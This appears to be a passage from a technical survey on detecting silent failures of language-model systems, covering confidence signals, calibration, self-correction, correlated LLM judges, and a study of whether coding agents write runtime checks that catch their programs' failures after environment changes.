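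Some failures go unnoticed because nobody set up a suitable monitor, and others because no monitor could have worked with the signals available. Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, calls the first kind incidental and the second structural. Among 36 public incidents that Bajaj could verify, 53 percent were silent, meaning they came to light only through an audit, a complaint or a manual review. The percentage is only a rough guide, because public incidents are not a random sample and one of Bajaj's categories is silent by definition. In one incident, much like the refund example, Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger that he could apply for a bereavement fare after his trip, which the airline's policy did not allow. The reply looked like any other, and nothing in the system compared it with the policy.

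The monitor is structurally unable to detect the sorter's errors under the refund policy only if it is limited to messages and predictions. Once staff start moving refund requests to the engineers, the company can log those corrections, which are too incomplete to measure accuracy but can reveal a problem. A small random sample of messages, labelled under the current policy, can both reveal the problem and measure accuracy. Labelling 100 messages would take an hour or two and could expose a failure that a million unlabelled messages would not. If the sorter were still 90 percent accurate, the chance of finding 22 or more errors in those 100 would be well under one in a thousand.

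## Whether a model can tell that its own answer is wrong

A labelled sample can show that the sorter now gets 22 percent of messages wrong, but not which of the unlabelled messages are wrong. To pass only the wrongly sorted messages to a person, or to try them again, the system has to judge each answer without a label. Researchers mostly use four signals for this, all of which come from the model that gave the answer.

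### Four signals

Token probability is the signal that takes the least computation to obtain. If the sorter gives "billing" a probability of 0.97 for one message and 0.55 for another, the second answer deserves more suspicion. For longer answers, programs usually average the log-probabilities of the tokens. That average measures how predictable the wording is, which depends only partly on whether the answer is true. If a model could phrase a correct answer in five equally likely ways, none of them can have a probability above one in five, while a fluent but false answer may score well. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) adds that a refusal such as "I don't know" can look as certain as a correct fact, and that wrong citations tend to look more certain than correct ones.

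Stated confidence is a number from 0 to 100 that the model adds to its answer when prompted. It works with any provider, but the number is just generated text, like the rest of the answer. According to *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026), a model's internal state contains a fairly accurate estimate of whether its answer is right, but the stated number is almost unrelated to that estimate. In a variant called P(True), the program shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true, and reads the probability of the token "True".

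Agreement requires several samples. The program asks the same question repeatedly with random sampling on, and measures how many replies match the most common one. Free text needs an extra step, because two replies can differ in wording and still mean the same. Semantic entropy handles this as follows, in the form that *HalluScan* (2026) sets out:

1. Sample K replies to the question.
2. Put two replies in the same group if a second model finds that each implies the other.
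3. Let p_k be the share of replies in group k.
4. Compute H = −Σ p_k ln p_k.

Suppose eight of ten replies to a customer promise a refund within five days, in different words, and the other two promise it within ten days. Then H is about 0.50. It would be 0 if all ten agreed and 1.61 if they split evenly into five groups.

The last signal comes from a second pass, in which the program sends the question and answer back to the model and asks for a review. A changed answer is a sign of doubt, and it may also be better.

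### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence signal is calibrated if it matches the actual rate of success, so that answers with a stated confidence of 90 percent are right 90 percent of the time. It discriminates if right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. A model can do either without the other. Suppose two models each sort 100 messages and get 90 right:

| | Confidence on the 90 right answers | Confidence on the 10 wrong answers | Calibration error | Area under the curve | Brier score |
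|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 90% | 0 | 0.5 | 0.090 |
| Model B | 99% | 95% | 0.104 | 1 | 0.090 |

The expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence, weighted by group size. The area under the curve is the probability that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting as half. The Brier score is the average of (p − y)², where p is the confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. It reflects both calibration and ranking, which is why it doesn't distinguish these two models.

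Model B is far more useful to a repair system, even though it assigns 95 percent confidence to answers that are all wrong. A rule that sends every answer below 97 percent to a person would catch all ten errors. The company would need labelled examples to find that threshold, and with enough of them it could also rescale model B's confidence scores to fix the calibration. No threshold works for model A, because it gives every answer the same confidence, and rescaling cannot separate them.

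Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, found that GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra greatly overestimated its chances of solving open problems, but its estimates helped distinguish those it could solve from those it could not. The model chose open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50 percent chance of resolving, and stated a probability for each. For the 87 that were clearly stated and still open, the average probability was 62 percent, but the model resolved only nine, or 10 percent. Its Brier score of 0.351 was worse than the 0.25 it would have received by stating 50 percent every time. It resolved four of the 17 problems it had rated at 75 percent or more, compared with five of the other 70. The area under the curve was 0.71, though nine successes are too few for a precise estimate. The model made these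 forecasts before attempting the problems, which is probably harder than judging a finished answer.

The best models do better on ordinary questions. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions, a quarter of which nobody could answer without having seen a particular object or event. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best (lowest) Brier scores, both 0.103, close to a human volunteer's 0.105. Gemini was right 82.7 percent of the time, so it would have scored 0.143 if it had stated 82.7 percent confidence for every answer. Its lower score means its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones to some extent. Five of the 15 models scored worse than 0.1875, the expected result of guessing at random and always stating 25 percent.

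Whether a model can tell that its answer is wrong depends largely on the task. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six frontier models on judging a writer's age. For five of them, confidence was either unrelated to correctness or tended to be higher when they were wrong. The study cites research that attributes overconfidence to the later stages of training, which reward good answers instead of imitating examples. More reasoning doesn't reliably help. In ConfidenceBench, GPT-5 scored 0.141 with low reasoning effort and 0.117 with the standard setting. But *Beyond Calibration* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.6's confidence was less well calibrated after solving logic problems than before.

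### Errors that every sample repeats

All four signals work best when a model is unsure, so they do badly when it makes the same mistake every time. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call an error self-consistent if the model's default answer is wrong and 15 randomly sampled answers all mean the same thing. Among the nine Qwen and Llama models they tested, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more.

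Tan and colleagues then measured how well several methods distinguished each kind of error from correct answers. The table shows the area under the curve across four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and two sets of factual questions. A probe is a small classifier trained on labelled examples to predict from a model's internal state whether its answer is correct.

| Signal | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
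|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Probe plus a probe on a second model | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

Of the methods that need no training, semantic entropy was generally the best at detecting errors that vary and the worst at detecting self-consistent ones. A self-consistent error has near-zero entropy by definition, while some correct answers vary a little, so the method can rate these errors as safer than correct answers. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports a similar weakness on questions about common misconceptions, where semantic entropy scored only 0.58. The probes did better, but they need labels and access to the model's internal state, which a company that rents its model seldom has.

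Larger models also agree with themselves when they are wrong. In Ding's *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), 53 members of a graduate computer science course drew 50 samples per question from models in the GPT-4.1 family. On the graduate science questions of GPQA Diamond, at least 80 percent of GPT-4.1's samples gave the same answer in 77 percent of the results, and that answer was wrong in 48 percent of those. When the smaller GPT-4.1 mini was prompted to reason step by step, the answer was wrong in 28 percent of its results with that level of agreement. These models date from early 2025, and newer ones get more of these questions right, so the rates are out of date.

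Taking more samples doesn't solve the problem. If the sorter answers "billing" 80 percent of the time for a message that should go to the engineers, the agreement settles near 80 percent as the program draws more samples, and the majority vote is almost always wrong. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, reanalysed Ding's data and found that fixed preferences of this kind account for 81 to 93 percent of the agreement in GPT-4.1's wrong results on GPQA.

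The new refund policy would cause this kind of error. With the old rule still in its prompt, the model would answer "billing" with high probability and high stated confidence, give the same answer in every sample, and confirm it on review.

### The debate over self-correction

The second pass is the only one of the four signals that can also repair an answer, and researchers have argued about it since 2023. The Self-Refine and Reflexion papers reported gains that year. In Self-Refine, a model writes an answer, then repeatedly criticizes and rewrites it. In Reflexion, a model writes down what went wrong in a failed attempt and reads its notes before trying again.

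Later in 2023, Huang, Chen and colleagues found in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that models struggled to correct their reasoning without outside feedback, and that reviewing an answer sometimes made it worse. According to *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026), critics also pointed out that some of the reported gains had relied on access to the correct answers. A program with that access can retry only the wrong answers, so it never replaces a right answer with a wrong one, but a deployed system doesn't have the correct answers.

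Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, asked whether models fail to correct themselves because they lack the knowledge or because they don't use it. The test places the same error in two positions. In one, the user asks for 1 + 1 and the program writes "The answer is 3" as the start of the model's own reply, then lets the model continue. In the other, the same sentence is part of the user's message. Tsui defines the blind spot as

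blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after an error in the model's own text / accuracy after the same error in the user's text)

Models often fail to correct errors in their own answers that they can correct in a user's message. This blind spot averaged 64.5 percent across 14 open models that do not use extended reasoning, and was 41.4 percent for Claude Sonnet 4. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89 percent on average, so the models often had the knowledge they needed. Tsui attributes the failure to training data, in which replies almost never contain an error followed by a correction. Training a small Llama model on 5,306 examples rich in corrections reduced its blind spot by 76 percent.

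Those errors were planted, however. When Tsui took mistakes that models had made on their own and showed them to the same models as user text, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 percent. A developer who presents the sorter's answers as a customer's would therefore probably catch few real mistakes. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) also reached a more favourable view in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*. They altered steps in the models' own reasoning and found that a range of open models often corrected the errors. The position of the error may explain part of the difference, since Tsui's planted text generally continued to a wrong final answer.

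Reasoning models had little or no blind spot in Tsui's tests. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, which contains many corrections, did slightly better after its own errors than after the user's on two of three test sets. Models like DeepSeek-R1 learned to check themselves through training that rewarded correct final answers. Huang and colleagues' condition still applies in a sense, because the outside feedback came during training. Such feedback can teach a model to recheck its arithmetic, but not facts that postdate the training, such as a company's new refund policy.

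Since these models correct many slips before they finish an answer, a separate review has fewer errors to find. Stav and colleagues tested reviews on five models and several tasks. The gains were largest on Boolean satisfiability puzzles, which ask for true and false values that make a logical formula true. These puzzles are hard to solve but easy to check. A review raised Claude Haiku 4.5's score from 75.6 to 93.6 percent and Gemini 3 Pro's from 97 to 100 percent. On the expert questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a review raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score only from 34.2 to 35.4 percent, because it corrected 10.6 percent of all answers but changed 9.3 percent from right to wrong.

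Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, gives a formula for this balance. If a is the accuracy before the review, r the share of wrong answers that it repairs and h the share of right answers that it spoils, then

change in accuracy = (1 − a) · r − a · h

Llama 3.1 70B started with 89 percent accuracy on yes-or-no reading questions. A review of its answers corrected 35 percent of the wrong ones and spoiled only 5.4 percent of the right ones, but because most answers were right to begin with, it made 122 corrections and 159 new errors, and accuracy fell by 1.1 points. At the same rates, a starting accuracy of 60 percent would have risen by about 11 points. When a model is 90 percent accurate, review has to correct wrong answers at nine times the rate at which it spoils right ones to keep accuracy from falling. Across 82 combinations of model and task, all with open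 models, reviewing every answer lowered accuracy in 39.

### When checking is easier than answering

A system that learns from its own output needs a way to prefer its good answers to its bad ones. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure whether it has one with the generation-verification gap. A model f generates many answers to each question, and a verifier g, which may be the same model, scores them. The program keeps the answers with high scores. If J is average accuracy, then

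gap(f, g) = J(answers that g accepts) − J(all answers from f)

Suppose a model generates 100 answers and 60 are right. A verifier that accepts 90 percent of the right answers and 40 percent of the wrong ones keeps 54 right and 16 wrong. The accepted answers are 77 percent correct, a gap of 17 points over the original 60 percent, so training on them could improve the model. A verifier that accepts 80 percent of both kinds keeps 48 right and 32 wrong. Accuracy stays at 60 percent, so the gap is zero and the filtering gives the model nothing to learn from.

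Song and colleagues measured the gap in models that had not been trained to follow instructions. On trivia questions, it was below one point for every Qwen2 model, including the 72-billion-parameter model, which answered 41 percent correctly. On small Sudoku puzzles, filtering raised the 72-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 8.8 to about 26 percent but didn't help the smaller Qwen2 models, so an easily checked task isn't enough if the model can't carry out the check. When the researchers repeated the cycle of generating, filtering and training on school mathematics problems, the gap shrank to almost nothing within two or three rounds. The models' answers also became less varied, possibly because the verifier rejected rare but correct ones.

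Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, do find a gap for facts, but under different conditions. They trained eight open models on invented facts, and the models could recognize a correct statement before they could produce the answer. The gap mostly closed with more training. When the researchers then replaced each fact with a new version, the models began to give the new answer, but when asked to verify, they accepted both the new and the old one. If something similar happened when a company retrained its sorter on a new refund policy, the sorter could file refunds correctly but approve answers under either policy when reviewing them.

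An executable test avoids this problem because running a program shows whether it returns the right output for a test input, however confident the model is. For the sorter, code can check the form of a reply, but it can't check whether "billing" was the right word unless somebody has encoded the policy. Most customer replies, summaries and advice also lack such a test, so a model reviewing them relies on the same knowledge that produced them.

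Even a strict test can check an answer only against the problem as written. Khaitan and colleagues used Lean, a program that verifies every logical step, to check each of the model's proofs. Two of the 11 solutions after the forecasts passed only because the written problems had left out a condition, so they did not answer the questions that mathematicians had meant to ask.

### Confidence when the inputs shift

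Confidence signals tend to get worse when the inputs change, which is when a repair system needs them most. As with SHIFT-JEV, the size of the decline depends on the signal. *Zero-Shot Confidence Estimation for Small LLMs* (2026) compared token probability with estimators trained to predict from a question whether the model would answer it correctly. Average token log-probability did at least as well as the trained estimators on familiar questions and much better on unfamiliar ones. The estimators had learned which kinds of question were easy, and that knowledge did not carry over to unfamiliar questions.

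*Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition Under Domain Shift* (2026) tested how well confidence detected errors when models that extract names from financial text were used on news and tweets. For a conventional classifier, the area under the curve fell from 0.92 to 0.63 on news and 0.62 on tweets. For a language model with half a billion parameters, a signal based on the probability of the extracted words fell less, from 0.80 to 0.69 on news and 0.72 on tweets. Agreement among samples was much better calibrated than these probabilities, except that the answers with the most agreement were less reliable than those with somewhat less. This fault is especially harmful because a system would normally accept the answers with the most agreement without a check.

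Training can make a model's stated confidence more accurate, and some of the improvement carries over to other subjects. *CALIBER* (2026) trained models on mathematics problems to state their confidence before and after reasoning, and their calibration also improved on science and trivia questions. But their stated confidence still didn't match their accuracy on these new subjects.

The most relevant test for the strongest models varies the documents an agent has to search. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) wrote 41 questions about invented financial documents and ran each three times. The agent had only the documents containing the answer in one condition and the whole archive in the other. The averages for stated confidence below come from combining the published confidence groups.

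| Model | Accuracy, relevant documents only | Accuracy, whole archive | Average confidence, relevant documents only | Average confidence, whole archive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 89% | 78% | 92% | 88% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 79% | 98% | 98% |

With only the relevant documents, GPT-5.6 Sol stated at least 90 percent confidence in all 123 of its answers, so a threshold at 90 would have caught none of its errors. Fable 5's confidence fell when the task became harder, but only by about a third as much as its accuracy. With the whole archive, 72 percent of the wrong answers across all six models came with a stated confidence of 80 or more. The original scorer had rejected some correct answers for their wording. More lenient scoring lowered the share to about 50 percent, but a threshold at 80 would still miss about half of the errors. Sánchez also works for a company and promotes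 traceable evidence as the alternative to confidence scores.

### Judges that share the model's mistakes

A second model might detect consistent errors that the first model can't. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6 percent of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made self-consistent errors. This low overlap is why adding a probe on a second model helped in their tests.

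Other studies find more overlap. Ding found that GPT and Claude models chose the same wrong options more often than chance would predict, at least among the smaller models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) shows how such overlap distorts the ratings of an LLM judge that relies on its own answers. Suppose the sorter mislabels ten messages and the judge would have given six of them the same wrong label. The judge approves those six, so it finds at most four of the ten errors. In the study, every judge overrated models that were less accurate than itself, especially those from its own provider or family. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers wrong when its own answers were wrong.

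Different kinds of judge can still make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with Jev, a model that picks from a set of options. The language models repeated nearly all of Jev's confident errors, even at high reasoning effort.

Adding more judges helps less than their number suggests. If n judges are equally accurate and each pair's errors have a correlation of ρ, a standard formula gives the number of independent judges that would provide the same information:

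n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 among ten judges. The formula gives 10 / 2.89, or about 3.5 independent judges, which matches their estimate. With the same correlation, even a hundred judges would be equivalent to fewer than five independent ones.

A judge helps more if its prompt contains information that the sorter's prompt lacks, such as the memo about refunds. With that memo, even a second copy of the sorter's own model could catch the misrouted requests, while ten judges from ten companies would probably approve them if they all worked from the old policy.

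## Whether agents write checks that catch their own failures

Asking a model to review every answer takes an extra model call each time. An agent can instead write its checks as code when it builds a system, so that they run automatically. This only works if the checks cover failures that have not happened yet. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (Cao, Deng and Kersting, 2026) directly tests whether they do.

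The agents write programs that make every decision without calling a model, as if the support desk replaced its sorter's prompt with a few hundred lines of rules. An agent runs its program, studies the failures and rewrites the code. New versions are kept mainly for how well they do the task. The finished program then runs without the agent, which is called back after a change in the environment only if one of the program's own checks raises an alarm.

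The study covers five simulated tasks. Seaquest and Kangaroo are arcade games, and Craftax is a survival game. In service autoscaling, the program adds and removes servers to keep up with traffic. In AppWorld, it compiles a daily report from music, payment and email apps. The main results use Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running GPT-6.1 Sol. The study repeats some parts with Claude Code and five open models. The programs were good at their tasks. Codex's autoscaling programs met their target in about 15 of 16 hours, compared with 0.7 hours before they were improved and 15.6 for a policy written by hand.

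In some program formats, the instructions required the agent to state what each rule relied on, such as what an action costs or how fast things move, and to write a check that runs at every step. The check returns "confirmed", "contradicted" or no verdict. In most domains, it raises an alarm once it has returned "contradicted" at least three times in an episode (one game or one simulated day) and more often than "confirmed". In AppWorld, one contradiction is enough to raise the alarm.

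Separate Codex sessions wrote most of the environment changes without seeing the programs. In one change, new servers take 15 minutes to start instead of three. In another, the payment app swaps the sender and the receiver in its lists. Cao and colleagues kept a change only if they judged the task still possible.

### Scoring detection and repair on the same failures

Each case u pairs one finished program with one change. Let J⁰ be the program's average score in the original environment and J⁻ its average over ten episodes in the changed one. The case is a failure if

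J⁻ < θ, where θ = ½ J⁰

A program fails if the change brings its score below half of what it was, so a Seaquest program that used to complete two rescues per game fails if it drops below one. The choice of threshold makes little difference. The checks miss 52 percent of Seaquest failures with a threshold of one half, 51 percent with 0.3 and 57 percent with 0.7. When the game was left unchanged, no Seaquest program fell below half its score from one set of games to another, so the failures are unlikely to be bad luck.

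A detector misses a failure if it raises an alarm in fewer than half of the ten episodes. Whether or not there was an alarm, the experimenters then call the agent that wrote the program, without telling it what changed. It can run the program in the new environment and revise it, and the repair succeeds if the new score is at least θ. Let d equal 1 for a detected failure and r equal 1 for a repaired one, and let F be the set of failures. The share that is both missed and repairable is

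G = (1/|F|) · Σ (1 − d_u) · r_u

G is the share of failures that the checks missed but the agent repaired. In autoscaling, Codex's programs with checks failed in 25 cases. The checks missed 16 of them and Codex repaired all 16, so G is 16/25, or 64 percent.

### What the checks missed

Cao and colleagues compared Codex's checks with two detectors outside the program. The outcome rule raises an alarm when an episode's success count falls below half the program's usual average. The general monitor, a statistical drift detector, learns the normal ranges of many recorded quantities from 20 ordinary episodes and raises an alarm when one leaves its range. In the table, the first number is the percentage of failures missed, and the second is the percentage of alarms on programs that still worked after a change.

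| Domain | Failures | Codex's own checks | Outcome rule | General monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | 168 | 52 / 23 | 7 / 11 | 5 / 69 |
| Kangaroo | 22 | 55 / 8 | 9 / 0 | 18 / 58 |
| Autoscaling | 25 | 64 / 13 | 8 / 0 | 0 / 52 |
| AppWorld | 28 | 89 / 0 | not available | 61 / 40 |
| Craftax | 8 | 0 / 32 | 25 / 7 | 0 / 100 |

In the first three domains, a one-line rule missed far fewer failures than Codex's checks and raised fewer false alarms. The comparison somewhat favors the rule because it uses an average from 20 normal episodes, which the checks did not have. The rule also needs a visible outcome, and an AppWorld program has no way to check whether its report is correct. The general monitor reacts to almost any change, harmful or not. Craftax is an exception, where Codex's checks caught all eight failures but also raised alarms on about a third of the programs that still worked.

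More sensitive checks would not have solved the problem in Seaquest. A check that raised an alarm at the first contradiction would have missed only 11 percent of the failures, but it would also have raised an alarm in 79 percent of ordinary games.

When called without a hint, Codex repaired 69 of the 77 Seaquest failures that had raised no alarm, all 37 in autoscaling and all 55 in AppWorld. More than half of these failures came from programs in formats without checks, which could not raise an alarm. Among programs with checks, the checks missed and Codex repaired 48 percent of failures in Seaquest, 64 percent in autoscaling and 89 percent in AppWorld. Most Seaquest repairs went well beyond the threshold. The failing programs averaged 5 percent of their original performance, and the repaired ones averaged 81 percent.

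Codex did about as well after an alert with no details as after a report of what the monitor had recorded. By contrast, *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (Fan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) found that telling models which assumption had broken raised their success rate at updating outdated instruction documents from 10 to 78 percent. Those models rewrote the text in a single round, whereas Codex could experiment in the changed environment until it found the cause. An alert with no details may therefore be enough only for an agent that can investigate.

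### A correct check that never applies

One of Codex's Seaquest programs steers a submarine toward divers to pick them up. One of its checks tests whether touching a diver adds one to the number on board. In one changed version of the game, divers near the submarine turn and swim away. The submarine keeps chasing them but never touches one, so the check never produces a result. Steering, firing and oxygen use work as before, so the other checks pass. Rescues fall from 3.6 per game to zero, and the program raises no alarm in any of the ten games.

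The check is correct, but it tests what happens after contact, and the change prevents contact. The failure is still clear in the records because the number of divers on board stops changing. The general monitor tracks how often that number changes and raised an alarm in all ten games.

To test whether such gaps in coverage explain the misses, Cao and colleagues added statistics from the general monitor to the programs' checks and left the programs otherwise unchanged. Adding statistics known to react to the change reduced the misses from 52 to 4 percent in Seaquest, from 65 to 4 percent in autoscaling and from 48 to 20 percent in Kangaroo. Adding the same number of unrelated statistics had almost no effect. However, the researchers defined the two groups by whether the statistics raised alarms for other programs under the same change, which makes the contrast less informative.

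Choosing statistics at random is a better test because it uses no knowledge of the change. The misses in Seaquest fell to 25 percent with 8 random statistics and to 4 percent with 32. The signal is therefore easy to find in the records. But some of these statistics may react to any change, as the general monitor does, so the test does not show that they would flag only harmful changes.

Counting how often each check returns a verdict also helps. In the diver example, the confirmations stop, which is a warning. Cao and colleagues used 20 normal games per program to set alarm limits on the numbers of confirmations and contradictions. With these limits, the original Seaquest checks missed only 15 percent of the failures. They had chosen the settings on the same data, but with those settings fixed, the method missed 11 to 20 percent of the failures in other Codex programs. It missed 48 percent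 in the autoscaling programs of six other models.

Checks may also miss failures because they repeat the mistakes in the code. *On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) found that tests written by a model after its own faulty code caught 14 percent of the faults, compared with 25 percent for tests written first. This probably matters less in Seaquest, where a fresh session of the same model did no better than the session that wrote the program. When Cao and colleagues later asked for a separate monitor, those by the original session missed 27 percent of the failures and those by the fresh session missed 33 percent. Gaps in coverage are also common in tests of ordinary software. *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (Shi, Luo and colleagues, 2026) examined 14,320 tests written by models and found that they concentrated on normal inputs and left unusual cases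 unchecked.

### Telling the agent what its checks are for

The standard Seaquest instructions described the checks as part of playing the game, without mentioning that the program would later run alone or that an alarm would call back the agent that wrote it. For a new set of programs, Cao and colleagues added a paragraph explaining that the game might change without notice and that only a broken check could bring the agent back. In it, they also told the agent to write checks that would break whenever the program could no longer achieve its mission, whatever the reason, but not in normal play.

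The share of failures that Codex's checks missed fell from 69 to 6 percent. All 16 new programs checked that rescues kept happening within a time limit, while none of the 16 written under the standard instructions did. Without these progress checks, the new programs would have missed 70 percent of failures, so their other checks were no better than before. The new programs also raised slightly more false alarms, in 10 percent of unchanged games instead of 6 percent.

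In AppWorld, the misses fell from 95 percent to zero. The programs had no direct way to check whether their reports were correct, so Codex wrote checks that got the same information in different ways and compared the results. For example, a filtered list from an app should match what the program gets by filtering the full list itself. The new programs were about three times as long, and the share of correct reports on ordinary days fell from 100 to 96 percent.

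Codex, then, seems to omit checks for its own failures mainly because it isn't told to write them. It could also recognize failures when asked. Given unlabelled records from its own Seaquest programs, it judged the program to be failing in 94 percent of the failing games and in 9 percent of the games with a harmless change. *KWBench* (2026) reports a similar pattern in office work, where models can explain a concept when asked but fail to apply it unprompted.

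The experiment does not show which part of the paragraph helped. The paragraph explained the purpose of the checks, but it also nearly specified the right check, since a check that fails whenever the mission fails has to track progress. The standard AppWorld instructions already stated that nobody would read the report and that a failed check would raise an alarm, yet the checks written under them missed 95 percent of failures. Telling the agent that its program will run unwatched is therefore not enough, at least with that wording.

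Cao and colleagues asked Codex for broader coverage without this guidance, telling it to record every kind of object and the range of every number in Seaquest. Its monitors missed no failures but raised false alarms in 99.8 percent of unchanged games.

The three open models that received the AppWorld paragraph still missed most of the failures. Qwen3.8-27B missed 84 percent with the paragraph and 94 percent without it, Mistral-Medium-3.5 missed 87 and 51 percent, and gemma-4-31B missed 100 and 86 percent. Mistral's 51 percent is misleadingly low because half of its programs raised an alarm every day. The three models also did worse at recognizing failing days from records, identifying 62, 50 and 10 percent as changed, respectively. Yet when called, each repaired at least 69 percent of its AppWorld failures. These models seem limited by their ability to design a check, although other instructions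 might work better.

Even a good check helps only if the system acts on it. Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, tested database counts with cross-checks much like Codex's. The number of records that match conditions A and B, plus the number that match A but not B, must equal the number that match A. If the database ignores the second condition, all three counts might be 120, and the check fails because the first two add up to 240. Seven open models gave wrong answers in 74 percent of the faulty cases without this check, and in 70 percent when it warned them. The rate fell to 18 percent when the models were allowed to answer that the count could not be determined, and to 1.7 percent when the harness withheld the failed value.

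### What a missed alarm costs

To estimate how much missed alarms reduce task success, Cao and colleagues replayed recorded episodes as ten-day deployments in which the environment changed before day 4. The first alarm opened the only repair session allowed, and the revised program ran from the next day. They measured value as total task success over the ten days, divided by what the original program would have achieved if the environment had not changed. A program that works normally for three days and then fails completely has a value of about 0.30. If an alarm on day 4 leads to a perfect repair, only that day is lost and the value is 0.90.

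| What calls Codex | Seaquest | Autoscaling |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| The program's own checks | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| The general monitor | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| A call on the day of the change | 0.86 | 0.83 |

For Codex, replacing the checks with the general monitor added 0.35 in Seaquest and 0.28 in autoscaling. Keeping the checks but pairing them with a perfect repairer added only 0.01 and 0.03, because Codex already repaired most failures. Mistral and gemma often failed to repair their autoscaling programs, so they would have gained more from a perfect repairer than from the general monitor. The monitor raised their value from 0.38 to only 0.46 and 0.47, and a perfect repairer would have added another 0.44 and 0.41.

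Part of the Seaquest difference comes from the limit of one session. In 24 of the 61 failing deployments, a false alarm used up the session before anything had changed. If such alarms didn't use up the session, the checks would reach 0.60 and the general monitor's lead would shrink from 0.35 to 0.21.

The general monitor also calls the agent when nothing is wrong. Across all 48 changed autoscaling deployments, including those in which the program kept working, its value was 0.89, compared with 0.74 for the checks. Subtracting one day of full task success for each repair session lowers these values to 0.81 and 0.70. The monitor has the higher value until the deduction reaches 3.7 days per session. Repairs might be that expensive for a company whose engineers must review each one, but probably not for a company that pays only for computing time.

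### How strong the evidence is

The failures are concentrated in a few changes. In Seaquest, five of the 25 changes caused 187 of the 295 failures across all programs, with or without checks. Cao and colleagues pooled all the programs written under the standard instructions and estimated the share of failures that the checks missed. Their 95 percent intervals, which allow for chance in both the programs and the changes, were 40 to 83 percent in Seaquest, 44 to 83 percent in autoscaling and 8 to 100 percent in Kangaroo. AppWorld's interval, 73 to 93 percent, was the only one entirely above 50 percent.

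The AppWorld result is less straightforward because Cao and colleagues changed how they counted failures twice. They first counted correct fields in the report and found no failures. They then required the whole report to be correct and excluded changes under which no program produced a fully correct report, which left 18 failures, two short of their planned minimum. After seeing this, they kept the stricter standard but included all 12 changes. The resulting 89 percent figure would be weak evidence on its own, but they then fixed the new criterion in writing and repeated the test with 16 new programs, whose checks missed 95 percent of 112 failures. Applying the earlier exclusion rule leaves 32 of those failures, of which the checks missed 88 percent.

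Of the study's 120 written predictions, 69 were right, 36 were wrong, and most of the rest were undetermined. Some of the wrong predictions make the findings more credible, because the researchers were not simply finding what they expected. Cao and colleagues had predicted that after Codex learned what its checks were for, the checks would still miss at least 30 percent of Seaquest failures and half of AppWorld failures. The checks missed 6 percent of the Seaquest failures and none of the AppWorld failures.

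Checks in live systems also miss failures that people later notice, although people designed or helped design most of these checks. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes 22 silent incidents in a personal assistant with 4,286 unit tests and 827 other checks. Wu, who runs the system, estimates that a person reading the output discovered about 70 percent of them. The sample excludes anything the tests caught early, so it can't show how often the tests miss failures. At Microsoft, people reported 38.3 percent of incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7 percent in other cloud services, according to *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025).

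Cao and colleagues tested programs, and checks for prompts may miss different failures. *PROMPTEVALS* (Vir, Shankar and colleagues, 2025) collects 12,623 criteria for checking the outputs of 2,087 developer prompts, such as a limit of five points in a summary. A reply can meet such criteria and still be wrong. Fan and colleagues' tool instead extracts the assumptions in a text document, such as the version of a software package, and compares them with evidence of what has changed. With the best model, it found 76 percent of known changes and raised no false alarms in 599 control cases. Package versions are public, but the support desk's refund policy changed in an internal memo.

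An agent that knew what its checks were for might still protect the sorter if it could read the log of messages that staff move between teams. It could write a check, similar to the Seaquest progress check, that raises an alarm when the share of moved messages doubles.

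## Tracing failures to a cause and rewriting the prompt

An alarm shows that something went wrong, but rarely where. The message sorter makes one model call per message, so there is only one call to check. An agent may take a hundred steps before it gives a wrong answer, and some of its mistakes may not have affected that answer.

### Finding the step that caused a failure

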